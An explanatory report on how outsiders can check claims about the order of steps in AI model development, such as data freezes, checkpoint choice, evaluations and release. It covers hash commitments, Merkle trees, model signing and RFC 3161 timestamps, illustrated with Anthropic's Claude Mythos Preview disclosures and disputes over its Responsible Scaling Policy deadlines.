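# How outsiders can check the order of steps in AI model development

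## Claims about order, and why outsiders cannot check them by default

An order claim is a statement that one step in the development of an AI model happened before another, or before or after a given date. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make order claims in their safety policies and in the reports that accompany their models, called model cards or system cards. A company may state that it finalized its training data before a certain test appeared, or that it finished its safety evaluations before the public got access to the model. Readers rely on these claims. The order matters because a test score means little if the model saw the answers during training, and a safety evaluation cannot have informed a decision that came before it. But the files and logs that would show whether a claim is true are on the company's own computers, where outsiders cannot see them and employees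 can change them.

Several techniques could make claims about order checkable. Cryptographers have worked for decades on ways to fix a file's content without revealing it, to date it, and to keep records that nobody can alter undetected. Machine learning researchers have added other methods, such as rerunning parts of a training run or looking for traces that the order of the data leaves in the finished model. What these methods can prove depends on which steps the claim is about and what counts as proof of order.

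### From data to release

To build a large language model, a developer first gathers text from the web, private sources and other models, removes duplicates and unwanted material, and at some point freezes the collection so that nothing more is added. The next step is pretraining, in which a program slightly adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, after each batch of text so that the model gets better at predicting what follows. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant that answers questions, uses tools and declines certain requests. This stage uses its own data, which the developer may still be collecting months after freezing the pretraining data.

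As it runs, the training program saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. A long run produces many of them. Near the end, the developer compares candidates, picks one, runs evaluations on it (tests of what the model can do and how it behaves) and releases it. Users get the release version, which consists of the exact weights and settings such as standing instructions and filters.

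In practice, a developer may test several versions of a model during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, describes taking "snapshots", or checkpoints, at various points in training. Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological risk on several snapshots and reported the highest score on each test. For the slower tests, in which experts probed the model for dangerous help and volunteers tried to work with it, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards. It argued from the automated scores that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model. This is reasonable when a trial takes longer than the schedule allows, but it means that "we evaluated the model" can refer to several sets of weights. Readers need to know which set a test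 used before they can sensibly ask when the test took place.

An invented developer with a tidier schedule makes the problems easier to see.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer freezes its training data |
| 1 April | Outside researchers publish a benchmark, a set of test questions with a scoring rule |
| 20 May | Training ends |
| 1 June | The developer chooses a checkpoint |
| 5 to 12 June | The developer runs its evaluations |
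| 1 July | The developer releases the model |

Outsiders can confirm two of these dates, because the benchmark and the model are both released publicly. They have to rely on what the developer tells them for everything else.

### Four kinds of order claim

Developers often claim that they froze their data before some date. On the timeline, the freeze comes a month before the benchmark, so the model should not have trained on the benchmark's questions, and a high score is evidence of ability. Researchers call training on a benchmark's questions contamination, and Anthropic's Mythos system card has a section on it. If the developer added web pages in mid-April, and some of them quoted the benchmark with its answers, the reader would mistake recall for ability. This can happen without anyone lying. A team that froze its pretraining data on 1 March may have kept collecting post-training data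 until May, and the report's writer may not have thought to ask about it.

A developer may also claim that it fixed its checkpoint before it saw the results. If it actually tested many checkpoints and kept the one with the best score, that score is probably inflated by luck. On a test of 200 questions with a true accuracy of 60%, chance alone typically moves a score by about 3.5 percentage points. The best of twenty equally good checkpoints would score more than six points too high on average if their errors were independent. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real figure would be smaller. On a test for dangerous abilities, where the developer would like a low score, it could select the checkpoint with the lowest score in the same way. A reader who believes that the developer chose the checkpoint on 1 June, before the tests of 5 June, will treat the score as an unbiased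 measurement, even though the developer may have picked it from many.

The most familiar safety claim about order is that evaluations finished before release. This order matters because the developer can still delay or change the release in response to the results. If a model is released on 1 July and the results arrive on 10 July, people have already used it for nine days. Some laws now require certain reports before release, so the claim also has legal weight. Even when the dates are right, the claim can mislead if the evaluations were run on different weights from the ones users got, as with some of the published evaluations of OpenAI's o1. "Release" also needs a definition, because a company's staff and selected partners often have a model weeks before anyone else.

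Finally, policies contain claims about deadlines and intervals, such as a promise to test models every so many months or to publish a finding within so many days. These promises limit how long a risk can go unexamined or unreported. Suppose the invented developer has promised to publish its evaluation results within 30 days of finishing the tests, and includes them in its report of 1 July. By its own dates, it took 19 days. If the tests really ended on 25 May, it was a week late, but the public report would look the same. These claims are hard to check because the period usually starts with an event inside the company.

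### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A public procedure such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size, from a one-line note to a set of model weights, into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one letter gives a very different one. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash.

This allows a developer to make a commitment by publishing the hash of a file while keeping the file private. Months later, the developer can open the commitment by handing over the file so that others can recompute the hash. If the two hashes match, the file is the one the developer had when it published the hash, not a later replacement. Until then, the hash reveals practically nothing about the file's content, unless someone can guess the content and check the guess by hashing it.

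A digital signature instead shows who vouches for a file. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a value from the file, and anyone with the public key can check that the value fits this file and this signer. A company that has signed its evaluation report cannot easily disown it later.

Neither a hash nor a signature proves when it was made. The hash of a dataset is the same whether someone computes it in March or in June, and a company can sign a document today that bears last year's date. A printed date is even weaker evidence. The cover of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, but the changelog inside lists edits from 10 April. Anthropic disclosed those edits openly, but a reader who saw only the cover would not have known about them.

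A date becomes evidence when someone other than the developer saw the file, or its hash, at a known time. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors technology companies' published policies, provides an example. Its *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's safety policy page and gives the time of capture (11 July 2026) and a SHA-256 hash of the text. A reader who trusts ConductAtlas's records can conclude that the passage existed by that day. That conclusion is correct, but Anthropic had published the passage 21 months earlier, in October 2024. The capture is also not evidence that the events in the passage happened as Anthropic describes them.

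### Two bounds

The ConductAtlas record is a latest-date bound: evidence that something existed no later than a given time. Its counterpart is an earliest-date bound, evidence that something came into being no earlier than a given time. To show that A came before B, one needs a latest-date bound on A and an earliest-date bound on B, and the first must fall before the second. Write *a* and *b* for the true times of the two events, *U* for the latest-date bound on A and *L* for the earliest-date bound on B. Then the whole proof is one line:

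*a* ≤ *U* < *L* ≤ *b*

Showing that one step came before another requires two bounds, a latest possible date for the first step and an earliest possible date for the second. In practice, people who want to document an order tend to collect two bounds of the same type. For example, the invented developer might publish the hash of its chosen checkpoint on 2 June and the hash of its evaluation results on 13 June. Each hash shows only that a file existed by the day of publication. The developer could have tested twenty checkpoints in the last week of May, chosen the one with the best scores, published its hash on 2 June and waited until 13 June to publish the hash of the results. Both hashes would be genuine and both dates accurate, but the claim that the choice came before the results would be false.

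An earliest-date bound on the evaluations would help. Suppose an outside party draws the test questions at random on 4 June and then sends them to the developer. Nobody could have answered those questions before 4 June, and the checkpoint existed by 2 June, so the checkpoint came before the evaluation. A photograph of someone holding a newspaper works on the same principle, since nobody could have taken it before the paper came out. This proves only that the developer fixed that checkpoint before it saw those questions, and it may still have run a similar test of its own in May.

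A developer can set a latest-date bound on a file by publishing its hash. An earliest-date bound is harder to set, because the file must depend on something that nobody could have known beforehand. For the claim about frozen data, the benchmark itself supplies the earliest-date bound. If its questions are about events in the last week of March, they cannot be older than that week, and a hash published on 2 March shows that the data archive already existed by then. This still leaves open whether the developer trained on that archive and nothing else.

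Deadlines reverse the requirement. To show that it published within 30 days of finishing its tests, the developer needs an earliest-date bound on the end of the tests and a latest-date bound on the publication, at most 30 days apart. For a report published on 1 July, it must prove that the tests ended on 1 June or later. Results that an independent service dated to 13 June would not prove this, because the date shows only that the results existed by then, and the tests could have ended in May. A critic who wants to prove a breach needs a latest-date bound on the end of the tests and an earliest-date bound on the publication, more than 30 days apart.

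In neither of two disputed deadlines at Anthropic did outsiders have the bounds they needed.

### Three days late

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. The original policy required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the effort that goes into training. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. A commenter quotes the original text in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

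*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (15 October 2024) reports Anthropic's first review of how well it had followed the policy. The company had fallen short in a few places, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late. On its policy updates page, Anthropic added that its teams had used the delay to get better at drawing out the model's full abilities, which made the evaluations more informative. It judged the risk minimal. The new policy lengthened the evaluation interval to six months and clarified how to count it, which Anthropic called ambiguous.

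The explanation is plausible, and a three-day delay hardly matters for safety. But Anthropic gave no dates for either round of evaluations, so outsiders cannot check the length of the delay. It is also unclear which dates they should compare. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* read the old rule as measuring from the completion of one round to the completion of the next, which is awkward for a company that does not know in advance how long a round will take. If the interval were measured from start to start, the same evaluations might have been on time.

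Companies rarely invent their own failings, so the admission is credible. But that is not a reason to trust Anthropic about the quarters in which it admitted nothing, or to trust other developers. If Anthropic had finished three days late and not disclosed it, outsiders would have seen the same thing as if it had finished on time.

### The Mythos risk discussion

A more heated argument began in April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, requires the company to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and shorter discussions of single models in between. Anthropic must publish a discussion when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report. It must also publish one "[w]ithin 30 days of determining" that a model used only by its own staff is in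 scope. Such a model is in scope when Anthropic determines that it could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Any model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically in scope.

Anthropic later wrote in the system card that it opened an early version of Mythos to its staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might do damage inside the company's systems. The risk discussion appeared on 7 April, 42 days after staff got access.

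*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the case that this was too late. If Anthropic determined on the first day that Mythos was in scope, the discussion was due on 25 March. Any determination up to 8 March would have put the deadline before 7 April. The evidence that Mythos was in scope is Anthropic's own rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The post also quotes an analysis by Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, which reads "significant" in the clause as describing the increase over public models, so a risk can be low and still qualify. The post is less sure of this reading, because "significant" may well mean a large increase in absolute terms, and the fact that Anthropic wrote a long analysis of the risk does not show that the risk had grown much.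 It concludes that it is unclear whether Anthropic breached the 30-day rule.

A stronger argument, according to the post's author, is that giving outside companies access to Mythos may count as a public deployment, in which case Anthropic owed the discussion when they got the model, with no 30-day grace period. Anthropic wrote in its risk update that it had released Mythos to a small set of outside customers after the internal deployment, and in its public announcement that many partners had been using the model for several weeks. These launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. The policy does not define "public deployment", but Anthropic cites the rule on public deployments in the system card when it explains its risk assessment, which suggests that it thought the rule covered a release well short of general access. One commenter objected that "public deployment"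 naturally means access for members of the public, and that the system card paragraph may be left over from an earlier draft or an abandoned plan for a general release. Others replied that Anthropic should not benefit from its own vague wording.

Anthropic seems not to have answered the post in public, but it did revise the clause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, applies the 30-day rule to internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of every model the company has already analysed in public. The 30 days still run from Anthropic's own determination, and the clause still sets no deadline for making that determination.

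Part of the dispute is about the meaning of words, which no technical record could settle. The rest is about dates. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic ever determined that Mythos was in scope, or when. If it never did, the 30 days never began. Outsiders also do not know when the launch partners got access, beyond "several weeks", or whether the 40 or so additional organisations in the programme got access on 7 April or earlier.

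Even the dates that Anthropic did publish do not always establish an order. joanv, in *joanv's shortform*, a thread on the same forum, pointed out that the new policy and the internal deployment of Mythos shared the date 24 February. Other commenters added that the first Risk Report seemed to have come out that day too. A Risk Report under version 3.0 covers the models in use when it is published, so whether Mythos could have belonged in it depends on which came first that day, and the dates alone cannot show that. One commenter suspected that the company had timed the deployment to keep Mythos out of the report. Another fairly objected that waiting until 25 February would have served that purpose far better. Version 3.4 largely removes this problem, because each Risk Report now describes the company's models as of a stated coverage date, up to 30 days before publication.

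Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, welcomed much of the new policy, but they observed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new transparency measures "still largely rely on self-reporting". In the policy, Anthropic promises to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it followed its main procedural commitments. This is a partial remedy, because the reviewer could ask to see when the company made its determination about Mythos.

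The two bounds would also matter for the reviewer. To find that Anthropic complied with the 30-day rule, the reviewer would have to establish that the company made no determination before 9 March. An internal memo dated to 20 March by an independent service would not be enough, because it would not rule out an earlier memo.

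## Fixing datasets, weights and plans with hash commitments

A developer can commit to almost any file by publishing its hash, whether the file holds a list of training documents, a set of weights or a plan for choosing a checkpoint. A plain hash is enough for a long file that nobody else could reproduce. A short statement needs more than a plain hash, because outsiders can guess the text and check the guess against the hash.

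Suppose that on 20 May the hypothetical developer writes only "5 June", the planned start of its evaluations, in a file and publishes the file's hash. A competitor with a laptop can hash every date in the year and find the match in a fraction of a second. The same method works for a test score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place, which has only 1,001 possible values, and for the answer to "did the model cross the danger threshold?", which has two.

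### Salted commitments

The remedy is to hash the message together with a random number, called a salt or nonce. To commit to a message *m*, the developer draws a salt *r* and publishes

*C* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that *m* follows directly after *r*. To open the commitment, the developer reveals both *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *C*. If the salt is 256 random bits long, a competitor who suspects that the message is "5 June" would also have to guess the salt, which is hopeless. The developer needs a fresh salt for each commitment. If it used the same one twice, opening the first commitment would expose the second to guessing.

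A good commitment is hiding and binding. It is hiding if *C* gives outsiders no usable information about *m*. Cryptographers define this with a game in which an opponent names two messages, the developer commits to one of them by coin flip, and the opponent guesses which. The commitment is hiding if no feasible strategy wins noticeably more than half the time. It is binding if the developer cannot find a second opening, meaning a different message and some salt that give the same *C*.

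Binding requires collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find any two inputs with the same hash. Preventing people from finding a match for a given file is not enough, because the developer could prepare two files with the same hash, one accurate and one flattering. Finding a collision in an *n*-bit hash by brute force takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, compared with 2^*n* to find an input for a given hash. For SHA-256, a collision still takes about 2^128 attempts, far beyond any computer. Older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 are unsuitable because researchers have found collisions in both.

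For a commitment to be hiding, its hash must look random to anyone who does not know the salt. Pre-image resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to an input, is necessary but not sufficient, since a function could have this property and still reveal the first letter of the message. Cryptographers usually prove hiding by treating the hash function as if it were perfectly random. This is an idealization, but nobody has found a weakness in SHA-256 or SHA-3 that would undermine it for this use.

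The format must also allow only one reading of the committed text. If the salt can have any length, the string "7315 June" can be read as the salt 731 with the date 5 June or as the salt 73 with the date 15 June. A fixed salt length prevents this, as do labelled fields. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for valuing training data that uses labelled fields. The prototype puts a model's weights and a random nonce into a JSON document, a text format in which every value has a name, and hashes the document with SHA-256.

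On the invented timeline, a salted commitment would suit the rule for choosing a checkpoint. On 20 May, the developer could write down that it will choose the checkpoint with the lowest error on a named set of texts, and publish only the commitment *C*. When it opens the commitment on 1 July, readers can check whether the chosen checkpoint fits the rule. If the developer has lost the salt by then, it cannot open the commitment, even if it followed the rule.

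### Merkle trees over a dataset

To open a commitment made with a single hash of a whole dataset, the developer would have to hand over the entire archive, which may run to many terabytes and include private or licensed text. A Merkle tree lets the developer open the commitment one document at a time.

A developer with a dataset of four documents hashes each one to get four leaves, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes the leaves in pairs to get *p* = H(*a* ‖ *b*) and *q* = H(*c* ‖ *d*), and hashes those together to get the root, H(*p* ‖ *q*). The developer needs to publish only the root. To prove that the third document is in the dataset without showing the other three, the developer gives the checker that document, *d* and *p*. The checker hashes the document to get *c*, hashes *c* with *d* to get *q*, then hashes *p* with *q* and compares the result with the published root.

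Each added level doubles the tree's capacity, so 30 levels are enough for 2^30 documents, a little over a billion. A membership proof takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes, plus the document and its position. The developer has to store about 34 gigabytes of leaves, which is small compared with the data.

Small design choices can weaken the tree. Xu and colleagues built theirs from unsalted document hashes, so anyone who receives a proof can test whether a neighbouring leaf is the hash of a known web page. A separate salt for each leaf prevents this. Xu and colleagues also use a common shortcut, duplicating the last node when a level has an odd number of nodes. As a result, a dataset of three documents *a*, *b*, *c* has the same root as a dataset of four documents *a*, *b*, *c*, *c*. This matters little for claims about which documents a dataset contains, but the root alone cannot verify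 claims about the dataset's size or how often a document occurs. The developer can avoid this by also committing to the number of documents. It should also mark leaves and inner nodes differently before hashing, because otherwise someone could pass off an inner node as a 64-byte document.

Showing that a document is absent is harder. One method is to sort the leaves by their hashes. If a disputed document's hash would fall between the leaves at positions 500 and 501, the developer gives membership proofs for those two leaves. Because they are adjacent, the document is not in the tree. The two proofs together take at most 1,920 bytes.

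Showing the two neighbouring leaves proves a document's absence only if the whole tree is in order. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could place the disputed document out of sequence at position 9,000 and still show the neighbours at 500 and 501. Either someone has to inspect all the leaves, or the developer has to use a tree in which a document's hash determines its position. This design, called a sparse Merkle tree, has one slot for every possible hash, so the developer can prove absence by showing that the document's slot is empty. Both kinds of tree conflict with salting, because a checker who does not know the salts cannot work out where a document belongs. Some systems for publishing encryption keys have solved this problem with a verifiable random function, a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but whose results others can check.

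A bigger problem is that absence proofs cover only exact copies. An extra space gives a document a new hash. If a web page quotes a benchmark question among other text, the leaf is the hash of the whole page, so the developer can truthfully prove that the question is not one of the documents. To catch questions quoted word for word inside longer pages, the developer could convert the text to lower case, remove punctuation and make a leaf of every run of, say, 13 words. For ten trillion such runs, the tree would have 44 levels and a proof would still take only about 1.4 kilobytes. Paraphrases and translations would still go undetected, and a model can learn the answer from them just as well.

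The hypothetical developer needs no absence proof for questions that the benchmark's writers composed after the developer published the root. Absence proofs are useful for material that already existed on 1 March, such as an old exam that the writers later adapted into questions.

### Hashing model weights

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, which one processor core can hash in a few minutes. But the same model can be stored as files with different bytes, and those files will have different hashes.

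A program that saves weights has to put millions of rows of numbers into some order and add names and other descriptions. This is called serialization, and two programs may do it differently. Developers also split large models into many files, called shards, and may split them differently for training and for serving. Training often uses 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, while the servers may run a quantized version, with the weights rounded to eight or four bits to save memory. Developers can also fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which they either keep in its own file or merge into the main weights.

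| Change | Hash of the main weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Another file format or number of shards | Changes | Stays the same |
| Rounding to fewer bits | Changes | Usually changes a little |
| Merging an adapter already in use | Changes | Stays nearly the same |
| Adding an adapter in a separate file | Stays the same | Can change a lot |
| New system prompt | Stays the same | Can change a lot |

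A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing. If the developer hashes its checkpoint on 1 June and an inspector finds on 1 July that the checkpoint on its servers has a different hash, the cause may be a new model or a routine conversion. Comparing the hashes doesn't show how much the two files differ.

Developers can reduce the ambiguity by agreeing on one standard form for hashing, with a fixed order of names and a fixed number format. Xu and colleagues sorted the names in their JSON document and rounded each weight to eight decimal places so that tiny differences in arithmetic would not alter the hash. Their commitment therefore fixes only the rounded weights, and their test model was a small text classifier. For a large language model, it is more practical to hash the stored bits of the original checkpoint and commit separately to the conversion program and its inputs. An inspector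 can then rerun the conversion and check whether it produces the files on the servers, provided that the conversion gives the same result every time.

A model's answers depend on much besides its weights, so the developer should hash the weights together with the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units a model reads), the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), the sampling settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, the tools it can call, and any filters on inputs and outputs. The developer can conveniently list each component with its hash in a file called a manifest, so that one hash of the manifest fixes everything. Some entries, such as a temperature setting of 0.7 or 1.0, are short and easy to guess, so the developer should salt each entry it wants to keep private. If the system prompt contains today's date, the developer should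 hash the prompt's template so that the manifest doesn't change every day.

Such hashes would be useful even if nobody opened them. A developer that tests several snapshots, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, could print the same short identifier next to every result from the same version. Readers could then see which results belong together and whether any come from the release version. They would still have to trust the developer to attach the right identifier to each test.

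### Signed models and served models

Developers who publish their weights have a standard way to sign them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025, which engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped develop. The software hashes each file in a model's folder, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature.

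The signer can use an ordinary private key or a free service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address, and receives a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. Using Sigstore means the developer doesn't have to guard a private key for years, which is where signing schemes often fail. NVIDIA has signed the models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and IBM supplies a signature file with its Granite 4.0 models.

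OpenSSF designed the scheme to protect people who download models against tampered copies. A signed manifest also helps outsiders check claims about order, because it fixes a version and identifies the company that vouches for it. The scheme does little for closed models such as Claude or GPT, since outsiders have no files to hash.

A user who reaches a model through an API, a connection over which programs send text to the company's servers and get text back, cannot use a published hash to check which model answered. Nothing in an answer is tied to the hash, so the company could publish the correct hash of its evaluated checkpoint and answer requests with a cheaper or newer model. Asking the same question twice does not help much, because the sampling is random and even the same weights can give slightly different results on different hardware. A user can run a copy of the model and compare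 many answers statistically, but only if the weights are public. An inspector with access to the servers could hash the files there, but this would cover only the machines inspected, at the time of the visit. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the program and files it loaded, could cover every request, but users would have to trust the hardware's maker.

On the timeline, a hash published on 2 June fixes which checkpoint the developer says it chose, but does not show that users got that checkpoint on 1 July.

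### Anthropic's fifteen hashes

Anthropic used hash commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, but it could not describe most of them because the software's makers had not yet fixed them, so readers had little way to check the claim. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues therefore published the SHA-3-224 hashes of fifteen documents (seven reports and eight demonstrations of attacks) in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). They promised to replace each hash with a link to its document no later than "90 plus 45 days" after reporting the flaw to the affected party.

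Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the hashes show nothing about the content of the files, which "could be empty". They named pre-image resistance as the property they relied on, and added that "for similar reasons" nobody could later produce a different document with the same hash. That second guarantee in fact depends on collision resistance, because Anthropic wrote the documents itself. The slip has no practical effect, since finding a collision in SHA-3-224 would take about 2^112 attempts. They did not mention a salt, but they did not need one because outsiders could not guess long technical documents word for word.

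Anthropic had opened none of the fifteen hashes by 17 July, 101 days after the announcement, and it is unclear whether it has opened any since. This was not necessarily a breach in July, because only hashes for flaws reported before 4 March would have been overdue by then. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the 135 days ran until 20 August. The period starts only when Anthropic privately reports a flaw to a software maker, so it had not started for any flaw still unreported, and outsiders cannot work out when most of the hashes fall due.

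The company later started a much larger register. On its vulnerability disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 SHA-3-512 hashes by 2 November, each covering the details of one finding. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hashed document is a JSON file with its fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, so everyone who hashes the same details gets the same result. When Anthropic publishes the details of a finding, a reader can download the file, hash it and compare the result with the listed hash. The file also preserves the first severity ratings, so if an outside firm revises a rating, readers can see both versions.

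The register does not open the April hashes, even where it seems to cover the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that one of their fifteen hashes was for a report on a way to bypass certificate checks that had become public that day. This was probably a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library. MITRE's *Botan* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, dates it to 7 April. Anthropic opened the register's entry on Botan on 2 June. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) includes the complete hashed file, and with it what appears to be the original email to the library's maintainer. But readers still cannot check the April hash, because this file is different from the April report and has a different hash.

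The Botan entry lists 28 March as the date Anthropic committed to the finding, but the hashed file contains a creation time of 14 May. If that time is right, Anthropic computed the hash no earlier than 14 May. Anthropic explains on the dashboard that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the hash. The file and its hash therefore show that the finding was the same when Anthropic revealed it as when it computed the hash, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the date of 28 March.

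### What an opening leaves unproved

Even a correctly dated and opened commitment shows only that the developer had a certain file. The file's contents may be false, and the developer may never have used it. Outsiders can test the contents in the Botan case because the library's code is public and its maintainer fixed the flaw. They can't test an internal evaluation report this way. If the invented developer opens a file that gives a score of 61%, readers know that the developer had written 61% by the date of the commitment, but the model may have scored 75%. If the developer also commits to the raw answers and the scoring program, a reviewer can recompute the score, but still won't know whether the answers came from the stated checkpoint.

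The same gap exists for data, since only records of the training run itself could link a committed dataset to the finished weights.

### Committing to many versions

A developer can also commit to several incompatible files and decide later which one to reveal. Suppose the developer expects critics to ask about two of its data sources, an archive of old exams and a discussion forum. It prepares four manifests: A lists everything, B leaves out the exams, C leaves out the forum, and D leaves out both. On 2 March it publishes the four hashes in four places, without saying what they are. It then trains on everything in A.

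On 1 April the benchmark is published, and its questions are adapted from the exam archive. The developer opens B. The hash matches, the date is right, and the developer can prove that B doesn't contain the exams, but the claim that the model never saw them is still false. If critics had asked about the forum instead, the developer would have opened C.

Extending the trick takes little storage. With ten doubtful sources there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible manifests, and their hashes fill 32 kilobytes. Somebody might notice 1,024 published hashes, but the developer can instead put all the manifests into one Merkle tree, publish the root, and later reveal only the convenient manifest with a proof of ten hashes. Outsiders therefore can't rule out the trick just by counting the developer's published hashes.

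To remedy this, the developer should state publicly on 2 March that this value is the only commitment to the model's pretraining data, and that it is the root of a tree whose leaves are single documents. Anyone who looked at the leaves could then tell if they were alternative manifests instead. Sequence numbers in a public log can show whether a second commitment for the same purpose exists. The developer could still ask a contractor to publish the alternatives under another name, but it would then have to explain why the commitment it announced was not the one that counted. It could also announce a clean manifest and train on something else.

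Anthropic's register includes part of this remedy. Anthropic says that it never removes a hash, that an edited finding gets a new hash and a new entry, and that withdrawn entries stay visible. Outsiders can therefore count its commitments, though they cannot see what was in an entry that Anthropic withdrew before revealing its contents. The total is also a poor guide to the number of separate flaws. In November Anthropic lowered several of its published counts after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates.

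How much the choice between versions matters depends on the claim. The April hashes supported the claim that Anthropic already had these reports on 7 April. Even if it had also committed to a hundred other reports, the ones it opened would still be genuine. The choice matters more for a claim that one particular dataset was used, because only one of the manifests can be the right one.

### Declining to open

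A hash commitment does not force a developer to open it. If a developer commits to ten evaluation results and opens the seven good ones, readers know that three are missing but not what they contain. The April promise addressed this with a deadline, but a deadline works only if outsiders can tell when it has passed and missing it has consequences.

Garrity checked the register about three weeks after its launch. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a post for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity reported that ten findings were past Anthropic's stated 90-day limit and still closed, and that another 168 were due to reach it within a month. Garrity also noted that the policy combines the 90 days with a 45-day wait after a fix, possible 14-day extensions and wider exceptions, which makes the real deadline hard to determine. Anthropic has since opened findings in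 dozens of projects. There may have been good reasons for the early delay, because publishing a flaw before its fix is ready puts users at risk, but an outsider could not tell whether there were.

Partial openings raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), the entry for a flaw in another cryptography library, has shown the description of the flaw since 2 June. But on 1 December Anthropic was still withholding the hashed file, because the file refers to other findings that Anthropic had not yet disclosed. Readers can see the description and the hash, but they cannot check one against the other. Anthropic could have avoided this by making each field of the file a separate leaf in a small Merkle tree. It could then have opened the title and description and withheld the passage about the other flaws. Each leaf would need a salt, because otherwise someone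 could guess a field that contains only "high" or "critical" in four or five tries.

A stricter rule is to assume the worst plausible content for every commitment that stays closed after its deadline. This removes the benefit of hiding a bad result, and it suits evaluation scores well. It is harsh on a developer that has lost its salt, or whose licence forbids it to show a publisher's text to anyone. The invented developer could protect itself by depositing the file and the salt with a third party on 2 March. The third party could then open the commitment to a reviewer even if the developer became unable or unwilling to. It should recompute the hash on the day it receives the file, because it can't open the commitment if the developer deposited the wrong file or salt.

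## Dating a commitment

A commitment supports an order claim only if outsiders know when the developer made it. Anthropic put its fifteen hashes of April 2026 on a page that it can edit, so outsiders must rely on copies that other people saved to confirm the date. A timestamping service is designed to provide evidence of the date by tying a hash to a time in a way that outsiders can check years later.

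A timestamp shows that a commitment was made no later than a certain date, and getting one is quick and often free. Showing that the commitment was made no earlier than a certain date requires a different method, which the developer has to plan before the work starts.

### A signed timestamp

Most timestamping services follow the internet standard RFC 3161, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain et al., 2001). It defines the messages a client exchanges with a timestamp authority, a service that signs a hash together with the current time.

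Suppose the invented developer timestamps the root of its dataset's Merkle tree on 2 March. Its software sends the authority the root and the name of the hash function, and can add a nonce, a large random number used only once. The authority never receives the data. It checks that the root is the right length for the hash function. Under the standard, it must not examine the root any further or name the client in its response. A developer that wants its name tied to the timestamp should therefore sign the file before hashing it.

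The authority answers with a token, whose main fields are these:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy | The rules under which the authority issued the token |
| Hash | The hash and the name of the hash function, copied from the request |
| Serial number | A number that the authority gives to no other token |
| Time | The time of issue in UTC, to the second or finer |
| Accuracy | How far the stated time may be from the true time (optional) |
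| Ordering | Whether the authority's tokens can always be ordered by their times ("no" by default) |
| Nonce | The client's random number, copied from the request |

The authority signs these fields with a key that it uses only for timestamps. The developer's software then checks the signature, compares the hash with the one it sent, and uses its own clock or the nonce to confirm that the answer is fresh. Without this last check, someone who controlled the network could return an old token for the same hash. The software should also check that the policy is acceptable and that the authority's certificate, which links the signing key to the authority, has not been revoked. A reader who gets the file and the token in July recomputes the hash and checks the signature and the certificate. The nonce doesn't help this reader, because the developer could have chosen it at any time.

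If the token gives the time as 12:00:00 and the accuracy as one second, the authority issued it between 11:59:59 and 12:00:01, so the latest-date bound is 12:00:01. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets out a baseline policy that requires an accuracy of one second or better. Two tokens can be put in order only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, which is two seconds if each is accurate to one second. But an authority that sets the ordering field to "yes" promises that its own tokens can be ordered by their stated times, however close they are.

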